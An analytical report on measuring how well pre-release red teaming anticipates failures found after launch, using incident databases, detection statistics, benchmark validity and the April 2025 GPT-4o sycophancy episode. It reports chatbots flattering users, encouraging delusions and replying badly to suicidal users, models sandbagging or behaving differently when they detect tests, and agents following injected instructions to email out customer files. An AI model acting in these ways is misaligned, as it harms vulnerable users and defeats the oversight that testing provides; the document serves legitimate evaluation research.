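|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Cases implied by those entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 |
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Separate individual cases among the OECD entries | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |

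Both of the 2024 entries in the AI Incident Database describe individual suicides. Of the 12 entries for 2025, six describe individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and three report safety tests in which researchers got bad replies from chatbots. The remaining three are general stories: a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, a statement from OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and an assessment, covering several platforms, of chatbot characters that appeared designed to promote harm.

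OpenAI's statement and the assessment of chatbot characters account for nearly all of the jump from 2 to at least 10,014, but neither describes thousands of newly discovered deaths. OpenAI's figure concerns people at risk, and it is closer to a measure of exposure than of harm because a user with suicidal thoughts may receive a good reply. Someone who plotted the totals without reading the entries would see an apparent surge in harm in 2025, though the increase came mostly from a change in the kind of document the database held.

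The three safety tests make up a quarter of the 2025 entries. For those entries, an analyst who wanted to compare developers' tests with harm in real use would be comparing tests with other tests.

Mengesha and colleagues read the 77 OECD entries for 2025 and removed duplicates and general stories. That left three individual cases, in which a total of four people were harmed.

For the larger estimates, the researchers relied heavily on OpenAI's figures. The company had reported that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that percentage to an estimate of all US chatbot users, which rose from about 34 million a week in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They also used OpenAI's test results to estimate that ChatGPT's default model replied badly about 60 per cent of the time until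 July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October.

On these figures, exposure tripled and bad replies rose by a factor of about 1.7, so bad replies per conversation fell by roughly 44 per cent. The framework labels the problem "mitigating", although the estimated number of bad replies grew by 1.6 million. The simulation gave that label a weight of 58.6 per cent, against 31.6 per cent for "unclassifiable" and 9.8 per cent for "escalating".

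Separating harm from exposure is useful, but the conclusion rests on one company's tests. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of bad replies by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's failure rates, so the improvement per conversation is essentially what OpenAI reported. OpenAI measured those rates on conversations it described as challenging. If models do better in ordinary conversations, the estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million are both too high. They also assume that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT, which is doubtful for companion apps that are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users.

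Individual cases in the AI Incident Database rose from two to six, about as fast as estimated use, so one could not have seen this improvement from them. The numbers are also too small to support a conclusion about the trend.

The calculation is much easier for self-driving cars because better data are available. US companies must report certain crashes to a regulator, and Mengesha and colleagues found 537 relevant reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimated that the distance driven grew from 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The simulation gave "mitigating" a weight of 91 per cent. By contrast, they could not classify AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors, or deepfake investment scams. Attackers don't announce failed attempts, so even the number of opportunities for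 harm is unknown.

### Media attention moves between themes

A database can misrepresent the mix of harms even when its total is roughly right. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of coverage. It finds that some themes have gained share, some have declined, and others come and go.

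A problem can grow while its share of incident reports falls. If privacy accounts for 100 of 1,000 reports one year and 150 of 3,000 the next, its share halves while the number of privacy reports rises by half. A developer that used these shares to choose topics for red teaming might test privacy less just as privacy failures became more common. Shares are still useful for seeing which harms journalists currently consider newsworthy.

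The themes in the AI Incident Database have changed as well. Chen and colleagues found that robots and self-driving cars were prominent between 2015 and 2018, that the focus then shifted to the wider social effects of algorithms, and that reports about ChatGPT and other generative AI surged in 2023. Booth reports that misinformation and discrimination incidents declined in 2025, while there were more incidents arising from people's interactions with AI, including chatbot-induced delusions. Some of these changes surely reflect which AI systems people were using. But a red team's record on discrimination, for example, could appear to improve because reporters had moved to another subject.

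The OECD also compares incidents with all AI news, which partly corrects for general interest in the technology. According to the monitor's website, incidents have fallen as a share of that news, but the OECD's team described the share as stable in a talk. Because the denominator is coverage of AI, it would rise after a week of stories about chip companies' stock prices, even if chatbot use did not increase.

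### What a before-and-after comparison can use

The databases are better at showing that a failure occurs than how often it occurs. After an analyst removes duplicates, general stories and tests, the remaining cases give a minimum number of reported harms. That number is also a minimum for actual harms only if the allegations are true, and a listing in the AI Incident Database does not establish that they are.

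The details in incident reports may be more useful to testers than the number of reports. In several of the suicide cases that Mengesha and colleagues discuss, people had confided in chatbots over thousands of messages. A red team that tries one alarming request at a time could easily miss a failure that develops over weeks. The incident reports give the team a specific situation to reproduce.

Dates help an analyst decide how long to wait after a launch before counting incidents. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* includes a chart of reporting lag, the time between an incident and the publication of its first report. The database can then take a long time to add the incident. For instance, it added a wrongful arrest from June 2021 between May and July 2026. A count made six months after a model's release will therefore be incomplete, perhaps more so for harms that surface through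 lawsuits than for those that people post online.

Trends are usable where the reporting bias has probably stayed the same. A comparison of similar harms in one country, from one database, over a short period is more likely to meet that condition than a worldwide total for all AI. Even then, an analyst should check whether an editor made a special search, as Atherton did for Kosovo.

The most serious gap for judging red teaming is the lack of a consistent record of the model version. The AI Incident Database has fields for the developer, the organisation using the system, the people harmed and the systems involved. Editors can name a model in the systems field when they know it, but there is no separate field for its version, and many reports name only the product. In Atherton's list for May to July 2026, at least ten incident titles refer to ChatGPT, while Incident 1569 names GPT-4o. Mengesha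 and colleagues estimate that the share of bad replies from ChatGPT's default model fell from 60 to 8 per cent during 2025, so an incident labelled only "ChatGPT" could involve any of several models with very different test results.

The standard incident fields also omit the safeguards in use, the amount of exposure, and whether the failure was present at launch. Researchers can add some information afterwards. For example, Booth describes a tool that uses a language model to sort incidents by type of harm and severity, though the tool's developers have not fully validated it. Researchers also need a rule for matching incidents to earlier warnings.

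Sorting database entries cannot show what the developer knew, so an entry is no better than a system card for distinguishing a failure that red teaming missed from one that the developer knowingly shipped. That information is usually in the company's files, which a regulator or court may be able to obtain.

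## How much of the gap comes from testing being smaller than use?

Even if a developer made all its files public, some of the failures that surface after launch would be missing from them, because users try a model far more often than testers can. Simple arithmetic gives the number of failures that competent testers should expect to miss.

Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to one message in 100,000, at random. If p is the chance of failure on each message and n is the number of messages, the chance that every reply is safe is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore:

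1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model fails on one in 100,000 prompts, a test of 10,000 random prompts has about a 9.5 per cent chance of revealing the failure. If users then send 100 million messages a day, the model fails about 1,000 times daily, and users send as many messages as the whole test contained every nine seconds or less. UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts ChatGPT's traffic much higher, at over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025.

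The table applies the formula to an invented model with 40 weaknesses, ten at each of four failure rates. The testers draw their prompts at random from the kind of messages users send.

| Failure rate of each weakness | Weaknesses | Expected finds with 10,000 prompts | Expected finds with 300,000 prompts | Failures per weakness in a day of 100 million messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 100,000 |
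| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1.0 | 9.5 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 100 |
| All | 40 | 17.4 | 32.1 | |

The testers make no mistakes, but with 10,000 prompts they find only about 17 of the 40 weaknesses. Users run into all of the other 23 within a day, whether or not anyone reports them. For a real model, nobody knows how many weaknesses there are at each rate, so nobody can say what share of the gap comes from scale alone. But the calculation provides a baseline, because a team that found 30 of these 40 weaknesses with 10,000 prompts would have done much better than chance.

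Developers can also try to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a small test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that each test prompt would produce a harmful reply, even if the model usually refused. They fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities and extended it to predict how the highest probability would rise with more prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, and the method assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as testers, but it still gives developers some warning of failures that haven't yet occurred.

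### What a clean test result can establish

Testers sometimes see no failures in n tests. The highest failure rate p still reasonably compatible with that result is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p. If the true rate were higher, the model would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every test.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AdvBench, a public set of 520 adversarial prompts. If a model handles all 520 safely, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174. If users made a million similar requests a day, that bound would still allow about 5,700 failures daily.

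A reader can't apply the rule without knowing n. For example, Anthropic's summary for Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use found no sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests. The upper bound would be about 3 in 10,000 if Anthropic monitored 10,000 completions, and a thousand times lower if it monitored 10 million. The rule also assumes the monitor recognises every case, which is doubtful for a behaviour that involves concealment.

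Kaur compares two hypotheses to work out how far a clean result should change a developer's mind about a model, which an upper bound doesn't show. One is that the model is risky and fails at rate p. The other is that it fails half as often, which counts as acceptable. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance that the risky model would produce it divided by the chance that the acceptable model would. A ratio near 1 means the result barely distinguishes between the two hypotheses.

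A risky model that fails on 1 per cent of prompts has a 0.5 per cent chance of getting through 520 prompts without a failure. A model with half that failure rate has a 7.4 per cent chance. The ratio of these chances is about 0.07, so someone who initially thought the two failure rates equally likely should, after seeing no failures in 520 prompts, put the chance that the model is risky at about 7 per cent.

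At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, both models usually pass. The risky one passes 59 per cent of the time and the acceptable one 77 per cent. The ratio of these pass rates is 0.77, so the same person should still put the chance that the model is risky at 44 per cent. The table extends Kaur's calculation to rarer failures.

| Failure rate of the risky model | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean prompts | Chance that the model is risky, starting from 50% | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
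|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 44% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 49% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 49.9% | 460,514 |

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can shift belief within a fixed testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds that the model is risky if a risky model's failure rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that for harms that rare, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

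How much evidence is enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds, it needs 915 clean prompts when the risky rate is 1 per cent and 92,097 when it is 0.01 per cent.

Kaur also points out that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. This is true for 520 prompts and a risky rate of 1 per cent, but it is less surprising than it sounds, because a single failure also favours the safer hypothesis when the risky model would fail about five times on average.

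### Why the attack success rate is not enough

The same reasoning applies to red teamers who adapt their attacks, if a "trial" means a whole campaign instead of a single prompt. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that would break 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If the campaign fails to break a model, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.9, or 0.11. A developer using a fixed set of prompts at a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would need about 4,400 prompts to learn as much.

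Now suppose the campaign breaks 90 per cent of unsafe models and 85 per cent of safe ones. It is just as successful against unsafe models as before, but five failed campaigns provide slightly less evidence than one did. If it broke both kinds equally often, a failed campaign would be no evidence of which kind it had faced. So the value of a test depends on how much its results differ between safe and unsafe models.

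These percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to obtain. Kaur suggests measuring the first percentage on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, and notes that companies often build such models but hardly ever report how often their tests succeed against them. For a jailbreak test, a model with a planted, well-hidden weakness would show more about the testers than a helpful-only model, on which even an unskilled tester would succeed. The second percentage is even harder to measure, because someone must first find a model that everyone agrees is safe.

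### Trials that are not independent

This arithmetic assumes that each trial is an independent chance of failure. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If 520 prompts come in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, they count as about 153 independent prompts under Kaur's correction. When an expert sends a hundred messages, each building on the last reply, the whole conversation is one trial.

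The assumption that attempts are independent can fail badly. According to figures that VentureBeat took from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a single prompt-injection attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. If attempts were independent, about eight would have given a 78.6 per cent chance of at least one success, but reaching that chance took 200. This is probably because some attacks work quickly in some situations and hardly ever in others, so repeating them adds little. A million users repeating the same few requests after launch may therefore reveal less than the formula predicts.

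Developers also need to state what they are counting. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported four bad cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts and did not report what share of the replies were bad, which is the rate that matters most to users.

A clean test is also weak evidence about prompts unlike those it contained. Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model may respond differently to the same prompt after launch.

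### Searching instead of sampling

Red teamers search for failures, unlike the testers described so far, who draw prompts at random. An attacker who studies each refusal and changes the request can find a weakness that ordinary users would take months to find by chance. AI4I (2026) tested leading models with automated attacks and found that nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks that adapted to refusals, while fixed templates almost never worked.

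Searching therefore makes up for some of the difference in scale, but it also changes which failures are found. Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare to come up in practice, and can miss common ones if testers look in the wrong place. For example, testers might find a jailbreak that depends on a string no user would type, while users find that the model gives bad medical advice in long, friendly conversations. The two sets of findings would have nothing in common, but this wouldn't prove that the testers were careless or that their discovery was useless.

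Finding a failure also doesn't show how often it occurs. Researchers are trying to estimate this by making the failure more likely, counting how often it happens, and then correcting mathematically for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) checked its estimates of harmful replies against brute-force counts and found them reliable with a tenth of the usual samples. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's weights to make rare outputs more common. In the setting that was easiest to verify, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling for events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion.

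Kaur's limit assumes that rarer failures need proportionally more trials, and Kaur acknowledges that a search method without this requirement would change the limit. Yang and colleagues' work makes such a method seem possible, but they used two small models, held the prompt fixed, and needed access to the weights, which few outside testers have.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated the probability of extreme behaviour using only the model's replies. Their method moves in steps towards more extreme behaviour and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. It produced estimates with as few as 200 evaluations. They studied excessively long and repetitive replies to artificially generated prompts, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often these behaviours occur in real use.

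### When can success rates be compared?

System cards often summarise a search as an attack success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions that together make comparing such rates meaningful. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately.

The first condition fails when researchers give one attack more tries than another. In an earlier study, one method generated 392 replies to each harmful request and picked the most promising, while the other generated only one. Their apparent success rates were 89 per cent and 31 per cent. If a request has a 1 per cent chance of working each time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98 per cent.

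Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether repetition alone could produce harmful replies. They sent plain harmful requests to a version of Meta's Llama 2, with no jailbreak, and sampled 50 replies to each at a setting that makes replies more random. At least one reply counted as harmful for 83 per cent of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in another study had scored 88 per cent on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point difference means little, but the result suggests that much of a sophisticated attack's apparent power can come from repeated attempts.

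The second condition fails when the judge, usually another language model, makes different mistakes on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two equally vulnerable systems, where half of the attacks on each actually succeed. The judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both, yet it reports a success rate of 46 per cent for one and 60 per cent for the other. This can happen if the judge flags 76 per cent of harmful replies and 16 per cent of harmless ones from the first system, but 90 per cent and 30 per cent from the second.

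The prompts can also be flawed. One widely used set of "harmful" requests includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the set's ten prompts about political activities clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited.

They exempt red teaming that only aims to show that a failure is possible, because that takes one example, not a rate. The problem arises when someone counts such examples and treats the total as a measurement.

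### Putting testing and use on the same footing

A failure discovered after launch is, in effect, the worst result from billions of tries. Comparing it with a success rate based on single attempts repeats the mistake of comparing 392 tries with one. A fair comparison has to adjust for the number of tries, and analysts can use the detection formula to do this if they can estimate how often the later failure occurs. Suppose testers ran 10,000 representative prompts and saw no failures. If the failure turns out to affect one message in 1,000, the test had a better than 99.99 per cent chance of revealing it, so something was wrong with the prompts, the judge or the version tested. If it affects one message in a million, the test had only a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, so the miss is almost no evidence about the testers' competence.

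The formula can't adjust for skill. Most users never try to break a model, but a few are very good at it, and once one of them publishes a method, thousands of others can copy it. Counting users or messages hides this difference. Developers could measure their testers' skill by planting weaknesses for them to find, and report the share they found.

Time matters separately from the number of attempts because attackers learn. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, while the public can study a released model for months and use techniques invented after testing ended. An analyst could compare failures found in the first three days after launch with those found later, though even the early ones would come from many more people than took part in the testing.

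Testers and users each have access that the other lacks. A tester with a helpful-only model may find a dangerous capability that no user of the finished product can reach, and counting it as a product failure would overstate how productive the testing was. Users connect agents to their own email, files and bank accounts, which testers can only imitate. If an agent fails because of something specific to one company's files, more test prompts would probably not have revealed it.

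## When does a later failure count as a miss?

The number of misses depends on how an analyst matches later failures to test findings. Suppose testers note before launch that a chatbot praises weak business plans. A month later, a user reports that it encouraged a belief in secret messages from the television. An analyst who files both under "telling users what they want to hear" will conclude that the testers found the problem and the developer released the chatbot anyway. An analyst with a separate category for encouraging delusions will count the second failure as a miss.

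Both analysts have a reasonable argument. The same flaw in training may have produced both replies, but a developer that had seen only the business plans could reasonably have thought the problem was harmless. Li and colleagues offer the option of counting a failure as new only if existing fixes would not have dealt with it. This sometimes resolves the disagreement, but not if the developer never tried to fix the first problem.

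A broad rule can both help and hurt the developer. It reclassifies misses as failures that the company knew about and shipped, which makes the testers look more thorough but the managers who approved the launch look worse. The company's lawyers might well prefer the narrow rule for that reason.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users quickly complained about the model's absurd flattery. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the problem and began withdrawing the update the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

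OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks before the launch. OpenAI ran automated tests of abilities such as maths and coding, along with safety tests focused mostly on malicious users. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of real users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Expert staff talked to the model themselves, which the company informally calls "vibe checks".

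Before OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, its automated tests generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some experts said the model "felt" slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests tracked sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged it. The company launched the update based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

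Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe a more specific warning, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told them the team thought the new version flattered users extravagantly and tried too hard to prolong conversations. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

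The table codes the update under three rules for what counts as a pre-release finding.

| What counts as a finding | Verdict from OpenAI's account | Verdict with the employees' accounts added |
|---|---|---|
| Formally logged in the launch review | Miss | Miss, unless the Slack channel counts as a log |
| Noticed by anyone | Known and shipped if "slightly off" referred to sycophancy, otherwise a miss | Known and shipped |
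| Discussed earlier as a risk | Known and shipped | Known and shipped |

OpenAI's statement that it "didn't catch this before launch" is therefore correct under the strictest rule. But "noticed by anyone" seems the best of the three rules, because a pre-release finding is something a person observed, whether or not they filled in a form. Under that rule, the problem was known when the update shipped, provided the Slack discussion took place before the launch, as the article's order of events implies.

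The other two rules have worse problems. If only formal records count, a developer can lower its count of knowingly shipped failures by writing less down. If any earlier discussion counts, there will be almost no misses, since large developers have discussed nearly every kind of failure anyone has thought of. Discussing a risk is also different from seeing it in the model about to launch.

"Noticed by anyone" still needs a limit, because vague remarks look more like warnings once people know what went wrong. If the experts say that most updates feel slightly off, and most of those updates turn out fine, a manager learns very little from the remark. To judge this, an analyst would need the experts' comments on harmless updates, which OpenAI has not published. A reasonable minimum is that the remark names the behaviour and the version, and was made before launch. A dated message complaining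 about the update's sycophancy would meet that standard, but "slightly off" does not because it names no specific behaviour.

The A/B test raises a different difficulty because its users presumably received flattering replies before launch. OpenAI measured their approval and treated it as a good sign. The company had evidence of the failure in its data, but no measure that would have identified it as a problem.

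Whether the sycophancy counts as a miss affects what OpenAI needed to fix. If testers missed it, the company needed a better test, but if they noticed it and were overruled, it needed to give their objections more weight. OpenAI promised both changes, saying it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and block launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B results look good.

According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on sycophancy and other subjects. The subpoena may produce more evidence. Dated messages from the tone team would show what its members had noticed and when.

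### Which version, and in which product?

An outsider looking for an earlier public warning about the April update might turn to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). In it, OpenAI reports that during early testing, including red teaming, some people spoke to the model as if they had formed a bond with it. One said, "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases looked benign but wanted to study how such attachments might develop over longer periods.

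An analyst using a broad category such as "emotional harm" could treat this as a warning about the 2025 update. One using "sycophancy" probably could not, because the card describes testers becoming attached to the model, while in 2025 the model flattered its users. The two documents also concern different versions. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI publishes system cards for big launches, but the April update had only release notes, which the company admitted contained too little information. Outsiders had no proper record of that version's testing to compare with what users found.

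Frequent updates also make it harder to tell whether a failure was found before or after launch. In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The emails were a post-launch discovery about the version then in use, but the company already had them as evidence when it launched the April update. An analyst therefore needs a separate launch date for each update and a list of what the developer knew by that date.

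The choice of version also affects the recorded length of the failure. OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced. But that version dated from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that it was among "the last couple of" updates that Altman had written were too sycophantic. An analyst who studies only the April update will record a failure that lasted a few days, while one who studies sycophancy in GPT-4o will record one that began earlier and continued after the withdrawal.

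Even results from testing the same update may not hold for the finished model. OpenAI often tests small changes separately before combining them. Its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may together have caused the sycophancy. A clean result for one change shouldn't count as a clean result for the combined model.

A matching rule must also specify the product around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a model's access to tools can significantly change what red teaming finds, including which risks it covers. Suppose testers saw a model without tools follow a malicious instruction in a document, and after launch an agent followed a similar instruction and emailed out a customer's files. The weakness is probably the same, but the testers could not have observed the leak in a model without tools. A sensible rule would record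 a match for the weakness and a separate result for the harm.

### The same incidents under broader and narrower rules

Nobody outside the developers has enough red-team findings to test several matching rules on them, but researchers have done something similar with warnings to investors. *Whose Risks Count?*, by Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, uses company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. These filings must disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important.

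The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from the three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. They used language models to sort both into the 24 types of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository. For 1,901 incidents, a company that provided or used the AI system had made suitable filings both before and after the incident. The researchers then checked whether those filings mentioned the incident's type of risk.

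For 950 of the incidents, or 50 per cent, they did not do so before or after. The researchers call these incidents "missed", but filings are not red-team findings. Companies write them for investors, mostly about what might go wrong, and may leave out failures that their testers know about, so the study can't show how much any red team found. It is useful for this comparison because of its method, especially the way it tests its matching rule.

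The researchers repeated the match with broader categories. In the table, "system failures" covers systems that break, make errors or come under attack, while "harms to society" covers disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem, and the concentration of power.

| Category used for matching | All incidents with no match | System failures with no match | Harms to society with no match |
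|---|---|---|---|
| 24 types of risk | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| Seven broad domains | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any harm from AI | 26% | 20% | 33% |

Broadening the rule from 24 types to seven domains made no difference to system failures but reduced the unmatched share of harms to society by 40 percentage points. The share fell because three of the domains each combine a harm to society with risks that companies disclose more often. One covers both damage to the information ecosystem and false or misleading information, so a company that had warned about inaccurate chatbot answers got credit for warning about damage to the news media. A system card with a single heading for misinformation could produce the same effect.

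Two language models independently checked the matches for 94 incidents that the study had counted as disclosed both before and after. Each model rated 89 of the 94 matching passages as describing the harm that occurred. In one error, the study had matched the poor performance of Tesla's factory robots to warnings about Tesla's cars because both concerned unreliable AI systems.

Many of the valid matches were very general. For example, the study matched false statements by Microsoft's Bing chatbot to a filing containing the sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed." The two models classified only 46 and 51 of the 94 passages as describing the harm for the same kind of system or use. If the sample is typical, and the later filings were no more specific, requiring that much detail would remove roughly 400 matches and raise the unmatched share to about 70 per cent. The same incidents and filings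 could therefore produce an unmatched share anywhere from 26 to about 70 per cent, depending on the matching rule.

Both readers in the check were Anthropic models, so they may make some of the same mistakes. They also read only incidents that the study had already matched, so the check could reveal false matches but not overlooked ones. An analyst of red teaming should also sample the unmatched cases, because each overlooked match would be wrongly counted as a miss.

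For judging foresight, the 50 per cent figure is also slightly too low because it leaves out 99 incidents whose type of risk the company disclosed only afterwards. Including them, 55 per cent of the incidents involved a type of risk the company had not disclosed beforehand.

A long list of warnings will match some incidents by luck. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year and matched them again. Companies had previously disclosed the type of risk behind 62 per cent of system failures, compared with 54 per cent in the shuffled data. Most of the apparent foresight therefore came from which companies had the incidents and when, and fairly little from warning about the right risk. For harms to society, companies had disclosed the type of risk in 1 per cent of cases, compared with 29 per cent in the shuffled data, a gap that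 luck can't explain. Anyone comparing red-team findings with later failures could run the same check with little effort.

Longer lists can also make a record appear to improve. The unmatched share fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026, as many companies added AI warnings after the release of ChatGPT. When a company began disclosing a type of risk, it had experienced an incident of that type in the previous year in only 6 per cent of cases. A developer could similarly make its record look better by adding headings to its system cards, even if its testers found nothing more.

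Requiring a match to a known company also changes the sample. Malicious use accounts for 43 per cent of all incidents but only 8 per cent of the 1,901 in the sample, largely because nobody had identified the company behind many of the scams and deepfakes. The study also excludes OpenAI, which did not file with the commission, although OpenAI was involved in more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

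### How long to wait

The matching rule needs a cut-off date, and an early one leaves out many failures. Among incidents for which the databases gave both dates, the listed date was a median of 117 days after the harm began. For a quarter of these incidents, the gap was 485 days or more. If harms that began on launch day had the same delays, a count that stopped after 90 days, the period Jones used for software, would leave out more than half of them.

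Waiting longer makes it harder to connect a failure to a version. In the first week after the April update, an analyst would have found many complaints about flattery and could have been fairly confident which version caused them. By November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported, *The New York Times* had found almost 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases matter far more than the early complaints, but the April update was in full use for only a few days, so other versions were probably involved in most of them. One solution is to publish counts at fixed intervals, such as 30 days, 90 days and a year, and to state how many failures at each interval have a confirmed version.

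Whether a failure counts as a miss also depends on the date assigned to it. *Whose Risks Count?* favors dating incidents from when the harm began. Using the databases' listing dates instead made 106 more incidents appear to involve risks that companies had already disclosed, because the companies had made new filings in the meantime. The same error could occur with red teaming. If users began to encounter a failure in January, the developer found it in March, and an analyst dated it by the first news report in May, the developer would appear to have known about the failure before it happened.

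### Failures that a test of the model could not have found

Some failures depend on how an organisation uses a model, and no test of the model alone would reveal them. Counting these as misses blames red teamers for something outside their job. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the October 2026 study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives some idea of how common such failures may be. The researchers assigned each incident one main cause, choosing the one most directly involved in the harm.

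| Main cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, organisation or governance | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour or technical failure | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

Two researchers independently coded a random sample of 150 incidents. Before they resolved their disagreements, their agreement on causes was 0.67 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only above 0.80, and the study describes its findings about causes as provisional. However, the coders disagreed most about distinctions between categories that the table combines in a single row, such as whether a system had violated social norms or broken regulations. The totals in the table may therefore be more reliable than 0.67 suggests.

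Red teaming could have found more than the 15 per cent of incidents caused by model behaviour, because testing for misuse is a large part of it. If students can use an image generator to make fake nude pictures of their classmates, as happened in Almendralejo, Spain, in 2023, a tester can discover that in minutes. Another 146 incidents, classified under deployment in the study, involved either users relying too heavily on a system or a design that made the system seem misleadingly human. In one, a fourteen-year-old died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. According to the study, no single message in such a relationship needs to break a rule, so testers would have to examine long conversations.

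Adding misuse and these 146 incidents to the model failures gives 639, or 48 per cent. A test of the whole product could also have found some of the remaining incidents. The study attributes the problems with Snapchat's My AI mainly to deployment, because the company had put a chatbot into an app with many young users. The chatbot discussed inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and a tester could have found this by opening such an account.

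A technical failure can also cause harm that no test of the model would predict. At a school in the Baltimore area, an AI weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The study codes this as a reliability failure. Testers could have measured how often the detector raised false alarms, but the student was harmed because nobody confirmed the alarm before the police acted.

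Other failures can't be found by questioning the AI system. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Amazon for keeping children's Alexa voice recordings after parents had asked it to delete them. An audit of Amazon's data storage could have uncovered this. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an argument, based partly on a public red-teaming event at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, that red teaming can't effectively assess harms that arise when people use AI in society. The Amazon case supports this argument, but the claim doesn't hold in general, because the My AI failure also arose in use and was easy to test for.

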